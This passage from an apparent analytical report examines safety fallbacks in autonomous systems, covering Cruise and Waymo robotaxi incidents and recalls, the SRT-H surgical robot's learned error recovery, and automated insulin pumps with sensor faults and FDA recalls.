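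That would have prevented the dragging but not the first impact. The recall covered only what the car did after a collision, so it did not address the car's acceleration towards the crossing, its failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision or its slow braking. NHTSA had opened its investigation to examine the much broader question of whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. It closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had shut down and none of its driving software remained on public roads.

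### When many cars ask for help at once

Koopman mainly advises that a robotaxi that has hit a pedestrian should not move until a person working remotely has confirmed that it can. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was using remote confirmation for a more ordinary problem, traffic lights without power. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

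Waymo (2026) explained what happened next in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes the software also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars stationary at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

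Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and after more than 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars after the rest. Some cars stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The total also includes stops for ordinary traffic jams, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how many stops involved a car waiting for confirmation.

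The harm to emergency services is clearer. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. At the same hearing in March 2026, a Waymo representative said that its cars had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury in San Francisco than human drivers. That may well be true, but crash statistics don't include deaths that could result from a car blocking an ambulance.

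Requesting confirmation from a remote assistant is a sensible precaution for a single car. But the power cut caused a common-cause failure of this remote fallback, because hundreds of cars needed help for the same reason and all relied on the same group of assistants. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment and was adapting them to the size of its fleet. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

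The threshold rule for intervening helps to explain the mistake. When an assistant answers at once, a needless check delays the car by only a few seconds. When there is a long queue, the same check can block a junction for minutes, so C_false is much higher and the software should request a check only at a higher level of uncertainty. A fixed threshold therefore can't be right for both a quiet afternoon and a blackout.

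Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet, CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports. A shortage of staff may not be the whole explanation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute if spread evenly over 11 hours. At that rate, 70 people would have had more than six minutes for each crossing, even if every one had needed a check. But the requests came in a rush, and the assistants also had other cities to deal with.

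In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests another possible cause, that robotaxi companies are bad at sorting and assigning requests when they have more than they can handle. Smith also saw some robotaxis blocking others in images of the jams. Answering requests in the order they arrived would not clear such a jam, because the car at the front has to move first.

CBS News instead reports that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed, but Waymo's filing describes only slow answers. Both may have happened, but most cars eventually drove on by themselves, which fits a queue of requests somewhat better than a network failure.

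Waymo has since made two main technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a whole region as having a blackout, so that its cars can cross more junctions without sending a request. SFCTA adds that the company has set up a way to prioritise urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training. Waymo would not tell city supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity for emergencies.

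The blackout marker should work well in the next blackout, but an earthquake could damage roads and cut communications as well as power, giving the cars other reasons to ask for help. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Koopman, who thinks regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo told the commission that the power cut had raised no safety issue for the commission's new rules to address, which is hard to accept given what happened to the ambulance.

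### Avoiding one hazard by entering another

In 2026 Waymo had the opposite problem on freeways, where its cars kept driving into places they should have avoided. The company's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

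One passenger, Elliot Slade, described such a drive in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. He said there were construction signs and flashing lights, and the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway.

Waymo blamed the May events on software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. Failing to recognise the zone is a missed fault, which better detection would help prevent. A car that recognised the zone but entered it to avoid something else chose a bad fallback. Driving software often gives each possible path a penalty for every hazard on it and takes the path with the lowest total. If the penalty for passing close to a truck is too high compared with the penalty for crossing a line of cones, the software will steer between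 the cones even though it has detected them. Waymo did not say in its account how many of the seven cars did this.

Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down is useful even when the software is unsure, because it does limited harm if there is no construction. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

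Incidents continued after the fix. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then halted driverless freeway trips nationwide.

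Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November for all 4,488 of its vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents, but so few incidents are weak evidence that the next one would be harmless, particularly to people working on foot in a lane they believe is closed. Waymo is still developing a remedy and is keeping the cars off freeways for now. This restriction is in effect an authority limit, and it works whichever of the two faults is to blame.

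Waymo filed another recall on the same day, about police directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November. The error resembles Cruise's in that a person who mattered to the car's next move had dropped out of view but was still there.

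### Stopping, moving aside or asking for help

Suppose that a car has stopped and its software is unsure whether moving is safe. Let *r* be the expected harm from each minute that the car stands there, *t* the number of minutes before a remote assistant answers, and *m* the expected harm of moving without an answer. If the assistant can be relied on to spot any danger, it is better to wait as long as

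*r* × *t* < *m*.

Suppose standing in a city lane does 1 unit of harm a minute and a dangerous move does 1,000. If there is a 0.5% chance that moving is dangerous, *m* is 5 and the car should wait for up to five minutes. If the car has just hit a person its software can no longer find, the chance might be 20%. Then *m* is 200 and waiting more than three hours would be justified, though in practice somebody would look under the car long before that. In a fast freeway lane, standing still might do 50 units of harm a minute, so with the original 0.5% chance the car should wait at most six seconds.

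Stopping and staying still is therefore the safer default after any contact with a person, or whenever the car loses track of someone nearby. It is a poor default in fast traffic or in the path of an emergency vehicle. *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, published by Futurism, describes a robotaxi that froze across a street in Austin, Texas, in March 2026, forcing an ambulance heading to a mass shooting to reverse and find another route.

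Moving aside is safer when the car is in a dangerous or obstructive place, has not hit anything, and can detect a clear route to somewhere better. Waymo told reporters that its cars should leave the traffic lane by themselves when they can. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have done this during the power cut without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required one.

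The car must also choose a suitable place to move to. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that one Waymo car pulled out of traffic into an area closed off by cones, and other drivers and robotaxis followed it in. Six Waymo cars got stuck, and staff needed about half an hour to clear them. A car may also move when it should stay stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that cars waiting for a school bus could set off again too early because the software classified them as being in the way. NHTSA is now investigating whether Waymo's fix for its school-bus violations worked.

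A car that asks for help still has to do something while it waits, so asking isn't a complete fallback. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of SAE's scale, which requires a person to be ready to take over. A level 4 system is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith has spent four years pressing SAE to set a minimum standard for that condition.

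Remote help is the best default for occasional problems in places where waiting is safe. A person may recognise something that the software can't, as Cruise's assistants did within seconds. Remote help is much less useful when hundreds of cars have the same problem, or when the event that confused the car has also cut its connection. The software therefore needs a limit on how long it waits for help, and an action to take after that. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, an undamaged car could cross as at any four-way stop, or pull over if there is a clear space. A car that has just run somebody over should have no time limit and should stay where it is until someone has checked that it can move.

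## A surgical robot that corrects its own mistakes

A surgical robot that misses its target can often try again, whereas a robotaxi or fighter jet in trouble usually has to stop or get clear of the danger. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learned to retry while performing part of a gallbladder removal. The name stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models. The software controls a da Vinci robot, which surgeons normally steer by hand from a console.

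The robot clips and cuts the two tubes attached to the gallbladder: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim et al., 2026) divides this work into 17 tasks. One arm grasps the neck of the gallbladder. The other puts three clips on the left tube, usually the duct, and cuts it, then does the same to the right tube. After each clip or cut, it returns to a starting position so that a person can load a new clip or change the tool.

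### Instructions in words

SRT-H consists of two policies, which are trained programs that choose what to do based on camera images. The high-level policy gives instructions in plain language, and the low-level policy turns them into movement.

In *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy processes the five latest frames from the endoscope, the camera inside the body, every three seconds. It produces a task instruction, such as "grab gallbladder", and a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me". It also flags whether a correction is needed. If the flag is on, the low-level policy receives the corrective instruction, and otherwise it receives the task instruction. The low-level policy then generates about two seconds of movement from images taken by the endoscope and two small cameras on the robot's wrists.

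The high-level policy is therefore the monitor, and the corrective movement is the fallback. Unlike a Simplex fallback, the movement comes from the same network that produced the failed grasp. Both policies rely on the endoscope, so a smeared lens could cause errors in both at once.

### From a missed grasp to a retry

A video on the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the forceps closing without catching the gallbladder. At the next check, the high-level policy can detect that the forceps are in the wrong place. It turns the flag on and picks a corrective instruction, for example "move the left gripper closer to me". The low-level policy abandons the grasp and makes that movement instead. When the forceps appear well placed, the high-level policy turns the flag off, the low-level policy again receives the instruction to grasp the gallbladder, and the robot tries a second time.

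Only the next check tests whether the correction worked. Because the high-level policy receives just five recent frames, it has no count of earlier attempts, and its input on a fifth attempt may look much like its input on a second.

Other videos show the clip applier overshooting its target and reaching around both tubes instead of one, and the robot recovered in each case. Reaching around both tubes is harmless if the robot corrects this before the clip closes.

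### Learning to recover

A robot that learns only from good demonstrations never sees the situations its own mistakes create. A slightly misplaced gripper gives it an unfamiliar view, which makes the next movement worse. The researchers therefore had a person put the instruments in a bad position, such as beside the tissue they should have grasped, then show the robot how to recover and finish the task. Hansen and colleagues report 5,155 of these recovery demonstrations and 13,188 ordinary ones, recorded on tissue from 34 pigs. During training, the flag was on for the recovery demonstrations and off for the others.

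Staged errors may differ from those a robot makes, especially since two research assistants, rather than surgeons, recorded them. The team therefore also fine-tuned the high-level policy on corrections people gave in words while the robot was running. This is a version of DAgger, a method that trains a robot on the situations its own actions lead to.

*SurgeCount* (2026) applies the same principle to a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges. The researchers let the robot work until it began to fail, then an operator steered it back to a position from which it could continue. They discarded the failing movements and trained the robot on the operator's corrections. The robot learns only part of its recovery behavior this way, because an operator also writes out recovery sequences and a visual check for each skill.

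After training, SRT-H's high-level policy chose the right task 97% of the time, set the flag correctly 95% of the time and chose the right one of 18 corrective instructions 70% of the time. With a check every three seconds, a 5% error rate means about one wrong flag a minute. The robot can tolerate this because it checks again three seconds later. If each corrective instruction had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, three in a row would be wrong less than 3% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a policy that misclassifies a view once will probably misclassify it again.

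The demonstrations also limit what the robot can recover from. Every recovery demonstration started with a misplaced instrument. To reuse the tissue, the team mostly used clips that could not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. The robot could learn from these demonstrations how to reposition a clip applier, but not how to deal with a clip locked in the wrong place or a bleeding artery.

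### Results on eight gallbladders

Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders that it had not seen in training, and it completed all 17 tasks on each one. The sample was small, and a robot that failed on 30% of gallbladders would still complete eight in a row about 6% of the time. People loaded the clips and changed the tools but did not otherwise intervene. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself six times per procedure on average, or about once every three tasks.

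In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot was about 41% slower, but it moved its instruments less, and did so more smoothly. The researchers had altered the instruments so that they would not clip or cut, which let the robot and the surgeon work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore helps judge how well the robot moves, but it leaves out the actions that could do lasting harm.

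The researchers also tested versions without corrective instructions, without fine-tuning on human corrections, without wrist cameras, and with a single policy instead of two. They say the two-level design made the robot better at recovering. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version without wrist cameras succeeded in seven of nine attempts across three of the tasks. It placed the first clip in all three attempts, but placed the third clip and cut the duct in only two of three attempts each. The full system completed all 24 of its attempts at the same tasks.

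The version without wrist cameras failed twice. That could be bad luck, but it matters because the cameras are too bulky to fit through the small ports used in keyhole surgery. Until someone makes smaller ones, only the version without them could operate on a patient.

### What the tissue left out

The researchers tested the robot ex vivo, on organs removed from animals. Such tissue does not bleed or move with breathing, and the camera has a clearer view than it often would in a living body. The robot still worked when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood. This tested whether it could recognise stained tissue, but dye does not keep flowing and hide the artery that the robot needs to clip, as blood can.

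Hansen and colleagues describe other simplifications in the training recordings. People had already dissected the tissue so that both tubes were clearly visible. A third robotic arm held the organ still, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking from the duct. The team also excluded about 10% of the tissues because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. A robot trained only on two clearly separated tubes may be least reliable in patients whose tubes are hardest to tell apart.

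The biggest omission is injury. The robot can retry a missed grasp because the gallbladder is more or less unchanged, but it can't undo cutting the wrong tube. Zbinden and colleagues saw this error when they ran SRT-H in a simulator that generates video predicting the results of the robot's movements. The simulator sometimes shows physically impossible events, so it is a poor guide to how often the error would really happen.

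SRT-H's loop is badly suited to preventing such errors because it checks only every three seconds, and scissors can close faster than that. Detecting a missed grasp afterwards is good enough, but the robot has to check a cut before making it, and that check should be stricter than the one for an ordinary movement.

### Whether to try again

The main argument for learned recovery is that long procedures give a robot many chances to fail. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 95% of the time, the robot would complete all of them only 42% of the time. If it could detect each failure and retry once with the same chance of success, it would complete them all about 96% of the time. Without retries, it would need a success rate of about 99.7% per task to match that. Kim and colleagues also argue that hand-written rules can't easily cover the variety of real tissue, whereas a robot can learn from examples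 of recovery.

Another attempt may itself do damage, since forceps that grip and slip several times can bruise or tear tissue. Under the training protocol, the researchers released the gallbladder between clips to prevent damage and put a rack under the organ so that it would not tear. A success rate for completed tasks does not measure this harm, because a grasp that works on the fourth attempt counts the same as one that works on the first.

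Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, causes lasting injury with probability *h*, and otherwise leaves the tissue as it was. If the robot keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of injury is

*h* / (*s* + *h*).

With *s* at 95% and *h* at 1%, this is 1.04%, hardly more than the risk of a single attempt. Retrying is then well worth it, but it does not reduce the original 1% risk, which over 17 tasks adds up to a 16% chance of injury.

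The result is much worse for difficult tissue. If *s* is 20% and *h* is 5%, a robot that keeps trying has a 20% chance of causing an injury. Stopping after two attempts and calling the surgeon lowers the chance that the robot causes an injury to just under 9%. Repeated failure is also evidence that the tissue is difficult, so the case for another attempt gets weaker each time. A surgical robot should therefore count its attempts and stop at a set number, which would be a form of authority limit.

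The researchers make a fairly modest claim about which errors the robot should handle, referring on their project page to "small, non-critical mistakes". Axel Krieger, who led the work at Johns Hopkins University, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise and could always take over. ZME Science reports that a person can already override the robot by voice or touchscreen, and that the team is considering uncertainty estimates to flag when it may be confused. Those estimates would help most just before the robot clips or cuts, while a supervisor still has time to intervene.

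### Living animals

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, a different group (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to remove a rabbit's appendix with two robotic arms. The training data came from a surgeon working on four live rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with motion sensors. The researchers then tested the policy on four more live rabbits.

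The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, taking between 15 and 34 seconds and finishing with an electrically heated cut. In the fourth, a safeguard on the arm's joints stopped the robot at the handover, before the policy had moved anything, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week with no visible abnormality.

The robot had much stricter rules for cutting than for moving. Current could flow only if the policy's request was strong enough, the policy had made two requests in a row, the cutting jaw was closed, the system was armed and a human operator's interlock allowed it. The jaw was closed whenever the policy applied current, so the robot could not burn tissue with an open instrument. The policy and the surgeon still had to keep the jaw from closing on the wrong tissue.

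The surgeon also had to tell the policy which stage of the operation it had reached. Software was meant to identify the stage from the video but agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing among the four stages. The researchers let it move only forward through the stages, so it could not undo a premature jump to cutting. In an earlier test on a rabbit cadaver, it typically reached the final stage within 11 seconds. SRT-H also depends on software that recognises what to do next, so its 97% accuracy on removed organs may not carry over to a living patient.

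The policy plans a short series of movements, carries out some of them, then looks again and makes a new plan. In the group's simulations, looking again after every movement instead of every third one raised the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port from 19% to 69%. Letting more of the vision network adapt during training made the policy copy recorded movements more accurately but behave less safely when it ran, so high accuracy on recordings is weak evidence that a robot will correct itself well.

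Yee and colleagues report no case where the policy missed a grasp in a live rabbit and then recovered, so their trials add little evidence about learned retries. Older robots, however, have corrected themselves in living animals. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, describes studies in which robots used vision to adjust their suturing, but adds that most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy.

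Controlling the camera may be a better first task for a surgical robot than cutting. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports live trials in which software controlled the surgeon's camera for entire operations. The view was better than with a human assistant, and people reported a lower workload. A badly aimed camera can still leave something important out of view, but the software can usually re-aim it without harming the patient.

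## Insulin pumps that adjust their own dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take sugar out of the blood, so they need it from injections or a pump. Going without it for many hours can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures, coma and death. An automated pump is designed to avoid both by adjusting the dose day and night, mostly without needing anyone's approval. The effect of a dose may not be clear for an hour, and the pump can't take the insulin back, whereas a surgical robot can check the tissue a few seconds after a bad movement and try again.

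### The loop and its delays

A sensor worn on the skin measures glucose through a thin filament. An algorithm predicts glucose levels and calculates an insulin dose, which the pump delivers through a short tube under the skin. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID* describes a typical algorithm, Control-IQ+, which predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, adjusts the flow of insulin and adds correction doses when glucose is heading too high.

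The system has to predict glucose levels because sensor readings lag and insulin acts slowly. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose by roughly 5 to 10 minutes. If glucose is falling by 2 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) a minute and the sensor is 10 minutes behind, a reading of 90 means that blood glucose is already at 70, the usual lower limit of the healthy range. Rapid-acting insulin takes about an hour to reach its strongest effect and keeps working for about four hours.

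### A simple dosing rule

A basic rule for a correction dose is

dose = (*G* − *T*)/*S* − *I*,

where *G* is the glucose reading, *T* is the target, *S* is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and *I* is the insulin already delivered that has yet to act. If the answer is negative, the pump gives no correction. Real algorithms also use the trend in glucose and vary the steady background flow of insulin.

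Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. At a reading of 210, with no earlier insulin still to act, the rule gives 2 units. Half an hour later, glucose may have fallen only to 200. A rule without *I* would then give another 1.8 units, and the wearer's glucose would fall far too low once both doses had worked. The rule with *I* subtracts the 1.8 units still to act and gives no more insulin.

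### When the sensor is wrong

Suppose true glucose is 190 but the sensor reads 110. The rule gives no insulin, although the wearer needs 1.6 units. Glucose stays at 190, which is slightly too high but not an emergency.

If true glucose is 110 mg/dL and the sensor reads 190, the pump delivers 1.6 units of insulin that the wearer doesn't need. That is enough to lower glucose by 80, to 30 mg/dL. Doctors treat anything below 54 as serious, and the wearer could pass out well before reaching 30.

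For the first hour or two, a sensor that reads too low is much safer than one that reads too high by the same amount, but not if the error lasts. The loop steers the reading to the target, so true glucose drifts towards the target minus the sensor's error. A sensor that always reads 150 too low will hold the wearer at about 260 while displaying the target of 110. If the sensor is stuck at a low number, the pump may withhold insulin for as long as the wearer trusts the reading. People who inject usually have a reserve of long-acting insulin in their bodies, but a pump supplies only the rapid kind, so its wearer can run out of insulin within hours.

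To fix this, the pump needs a second source of information, usually a finger-prick blood test. Dosing more often or predicting better would not help, because every calculation would still start from the same wrong glucose reading.

### Why stopping insulin is a slow correction

A pump that has given too much insulin can only stop giving more. If the background flow is 1 unit an hour, the pump has to stay off for 96 minutes to withhold the 1.6 units it gave by mistake. By then the mistaken dose has had its strongest effect. Withholding insulin also takes time to help, because the withheld insulin would have taken time to work.

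Suspending insulin therefore works best before a low, when the algorithm predicts one. Once glucose is dangerously low, the wearer needs sugar, which the pump can't supply. Researchers have tested pumps that also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, but ordinary pumps carry only insulin. Their wearers have to take sugar themselves, but may be asleep or confused. Cockpit warnings similarly failed to save pilots who were unconscious.

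### Safeguards and their limits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these pumps. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers any device that measures something in a patient's body and automatically adjusts treatment in response, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines. It suggests limits on each dose, on how fast the dose can change, and on the total delivered over time, including whatever the body has not yet responded to.

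In the example of the falsely high reading, a cap of 0.8 units would have left the wearer at 70 instead of 30. The same cap would be a nuisance for someone whose glucose really is 300, because that person needs 3.8 units and would at first get about a fifth of that.

Software can also reject implausible readings. A jump from 110 to 190 in five minutes is faster than glucose normally changes, so the pump should treat it as suspect. But this check would miss a sensor that has read 80 too low since the wearer put it on, because the error causes no jump. A stronger check would use the pump's record of insulin delivery. If insulin has been off for three hours and the reading still has not risen, either the sensor is wrong or something else, such as exercise or alcohol, is keeping glucose down. The pump can't tell which, and adding insulin would be dangerous if the reading were right, so it should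 prompt the wearer to do a finger-prick test.

Missing readings create a similar problem. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) concerns a version of Tandem's software that misjudged the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data when glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end. The pump could deliver too much or too little insulin as a result. For example, if glucose was 260 before a 20-minute gap and 200 after it, it is falling by 3 a minute and, at that rate, will reach the target of 110 in half an hour with no more insulin. Software that wrongly treated glucose as steady at 200 would give 1.8 units.

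Tandem told customers to turn Control-IQ+ off and let the pump deliver insulin at its preprogrammed rates. The FDA guidance also recommends this kind of fallback, giving the example of a device that loses its sensor, alerts the user and continues at a preset level. The preset rate plays the same role as the simple, trusted controller in the Simplex architecture, which researchers have also tried on an artificial pancreas.

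A preset rate does not need a working sensor, but it isn't always safe. If automatic mode has just delivered a large correction, the preset rate adds more insulin while that correction is still acting. Under the guidance, the device should therefore show the user how much insulin it has delivered and why it changed mode. When automatic mode resumes, the device should ask the user to enter any insulin they took in the meantime, or its value for *I* will be too low.

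Alarms are the remaining safeguard, and they work only if somebody responds. Under the guidance, makers should allow for the time a user needs to react, which could be hours for a pump worn overnight.

### Trial results

Trials usually measure how much of the time glucose stays within a target range. In *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*, 29 adults with well-controlled type 1 diabetes used a closed loop and their usual pump therapy in random order. Their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 76.2% of the time with the closed loop and 65.6% with their usual therapy, a difference of about two and a half hours a day.

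*Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* followed 46 people using a closed loop and 40 in a control group for 12 weeks. Nobody in either group had an episode of severe low blood sugar. One person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis because the infusion set, which carries insulin from the pump into the body, had failed. The lack of severe lows is encouraging, but 46 people over about three months add up to only 11.5 years of use. Even if the system caused one severe low for every four years of use, there would be about a 6% chance of none occurring in a trial that size.

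A more demanding test is to let the software manage glucose without the wearer announcing meals. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* tested this in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. Each spent 20 days on the closed loop and 20 days on standard treatment, in random order. Their glucose was in a narrower range, 100 to 180 mg/dL, for 52.8% of the time on the closed loop and 37.7% on standard treatment. The one severe low came during the closed-loop period, while the loop was not operating. The algorithm can't fairly be blamed for it, but anyone deciding whether to use the system should count it, because every automated pump spends some time with its automation off.

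The pivotal trial of Control-IQ+ in type 2 diabetes was much larger, with more than 300 people. According to Tandem Diabetes Care (2026), HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the past few months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with the pump and by 0.3 in the control group. Nobody developed ketoacidosis.

Trials in children have had more mixed results. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a systematic review, found no trial in which automation increased the time children spent with low glucose. Severe lows were rare and about as common with automation as without. In one six-month trial, for example, there were four with automation and three without, and in a 24-month trial there were three with automation and one without. Among very young children, however, 60% of those using a closed loop had an adverse event of some kind, compared with 32% of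 those on standard care.

The review also notes that the trials attributed ketoacidosis to failed infusion sets or to people not using the device as instructed, never to the algorithm. That is fair to the algorithm, but the system does not directly measure how much insulin has entered the body. It measures glucose and records how much insulin the pump has pushed out.

### Abbott's faulty sensors

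In November 2025 the sensor maker Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors were giving falsely low readings. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one of several production lines and said it had fixed the problem. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half of them had already been used or had expired. Worldwide, it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths that might be connected to the fault. Fifty-seven of the events and none of the deaths were in the United States.

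By 7 January 2026, serious injuries had risen to 860, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, while the number of deaths had not changed. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. It told patients to throw away the affected sensors and to use a blood glucose meter whenever a reading did not match their symptoms.

The 57 reported events among about 1.5 million American sensors amount to one for every 26,000. The true rate is probably higher, because some of those sensors expired unused and people don't report every injury. It is still low enough that a wearer would have little reason to suspect any particular sensor.

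Abbott announced that internal testing had found the fault, but its *Urgent Medical Device Correction* says the company learned of it from users who reported false lows. Both are probably true, with the reports leading to the tests. Either way, the sensors did not flag the fault, and people found it by comparing the readings with something else, such as a finger-prick test or how they felt.

The FDA warns that a person who believes a false low reading may eat too much sugar, or skip or delay insulin. If the sensor is connected to an automated pump, the software can withhold insulin without any decision by the wearer. Abbott lists four automated systems that work with the Libre 3 Plus: the iLet, Omnipod 5, t:slim X2 and twiist. The recall notice also explains how people with a connected insulin device can find their sensor's serial number, so some of the faulty sensors may well have been controlling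 pumps.

Neither Abbott's announcement nor the FDA's notice lists injuries among automated pump users separately, so the 860 injuries and seven deaths cannot be attributed to automation. A false low seems likely to be more dangerous with an automated pump, because the software acts on every reading and the wearer has no long-acting insulin in reserve. Abbott could test this by publishing separate figures for people with and without automated pumps, along with the number of people in each group.

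Some Abbott sensors had the opposite fault in 2024. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* covers three lots of Libre 3 sensors, a small number of which could read too high, and reports two injuries and no deaths. Far fewer sensors were involved, so the much smaller toll does not show that false highs are less dangerous than false lows.

### The recalls of 2026

Insulet's Omnipod 5 pump is a disposable pod that sticks to the skin, and some pods could deliver less insulin than the software had set. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* reports 476 serious injuries and no deaths as of 17 April 2026. It warns users not to rely only on alarms, because the fault could occur without triggering one.

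The pod does have an alert that may help, which tells the wearer to investigate if glucose stays high while the software is already giving as much insulin as its limits allow. According to ItsRecalled, a website that republishes FDA records, this alert responds to the high glucose and the dose limit rather than to the leak. It therefore comes only after the wearer has been short of insulin for some time. A small leak may never trigger it, because the software can make up the shortfall by increasing the dose.

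A separate fault led to a second Omnipod correction that spring. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reports that some pods could have a small tear in the tube just above the skin. The correction covered about 7 million pods, with 24 reports of serious harm and no deaths.

The largest number of injuries came from a safeguard in Tandem's Mobi pump, which stops delivering insulin if it detects an occlusion, or blockage, and does not restart until the wearer acknowledges the alarm and resumes treatment. Some pumps detected blockages that did not exist. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which relays the agency's notice of November 2026, reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths as of 28 October. That is more injuries than Abbott had reported from its faulty sensors, although neither figure is a rate.

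Stopping a pump when it detects a blockage achieves little, because a blocked pump is already failing to deliver insulin. Most of the benefit comes from the alarm, although stopping does prevent pressure from building up and releasing a sudden dose when the blockage clears. After a false trigger, the pump cuts off a working supply, and a wearer who sleeps through the alarm gets no insulin until morning. In the terms of the threshold rule, C_avoided is small and C_false is large, so the pump should need strong evidence before it stops. It might also do better to try a small dose again after a few minutes, up to a fixed number of attempts.

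The evidence of a blockage has to be especially strong before a pump stops the insulin, because pumps check so often. A pump that checked every five minutes would make 288 checks a day. Even if its monitor correctly identified a clear tube 99.99% of the time, it would stop the insulin needlessly about once every five weeks.

Tandem had already had trouble with a self-check the year before. Its Mobi pump has a small motor that vibrates to alert the wearer, and the software monitors the current through that motor. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, which the agency classified in November 2025, says that the software could wrongly detect a motor failure. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app. Tandem had reported four serious injuries. Losing vibration would make the pump less safe, but the shutdown interrupted treatment when the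 pump could still deliver insulin and sound an audible alarm.

False triggers can also add insulin. PlainRecalls, another site that copies FDA records, lists an October 2025 recall of 122,958 Tandem units because a software defect could cause the pump to give an unexpected automatic correction dose when used with a Dexcom G7 sensor. The FDA rated the recall moderate. An unwanted dose can cause harm faster than an unwanted suspension, but it happens once and wears off, while the Mobi stays off until someone restarts it.

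### What the FDA asks makers to show

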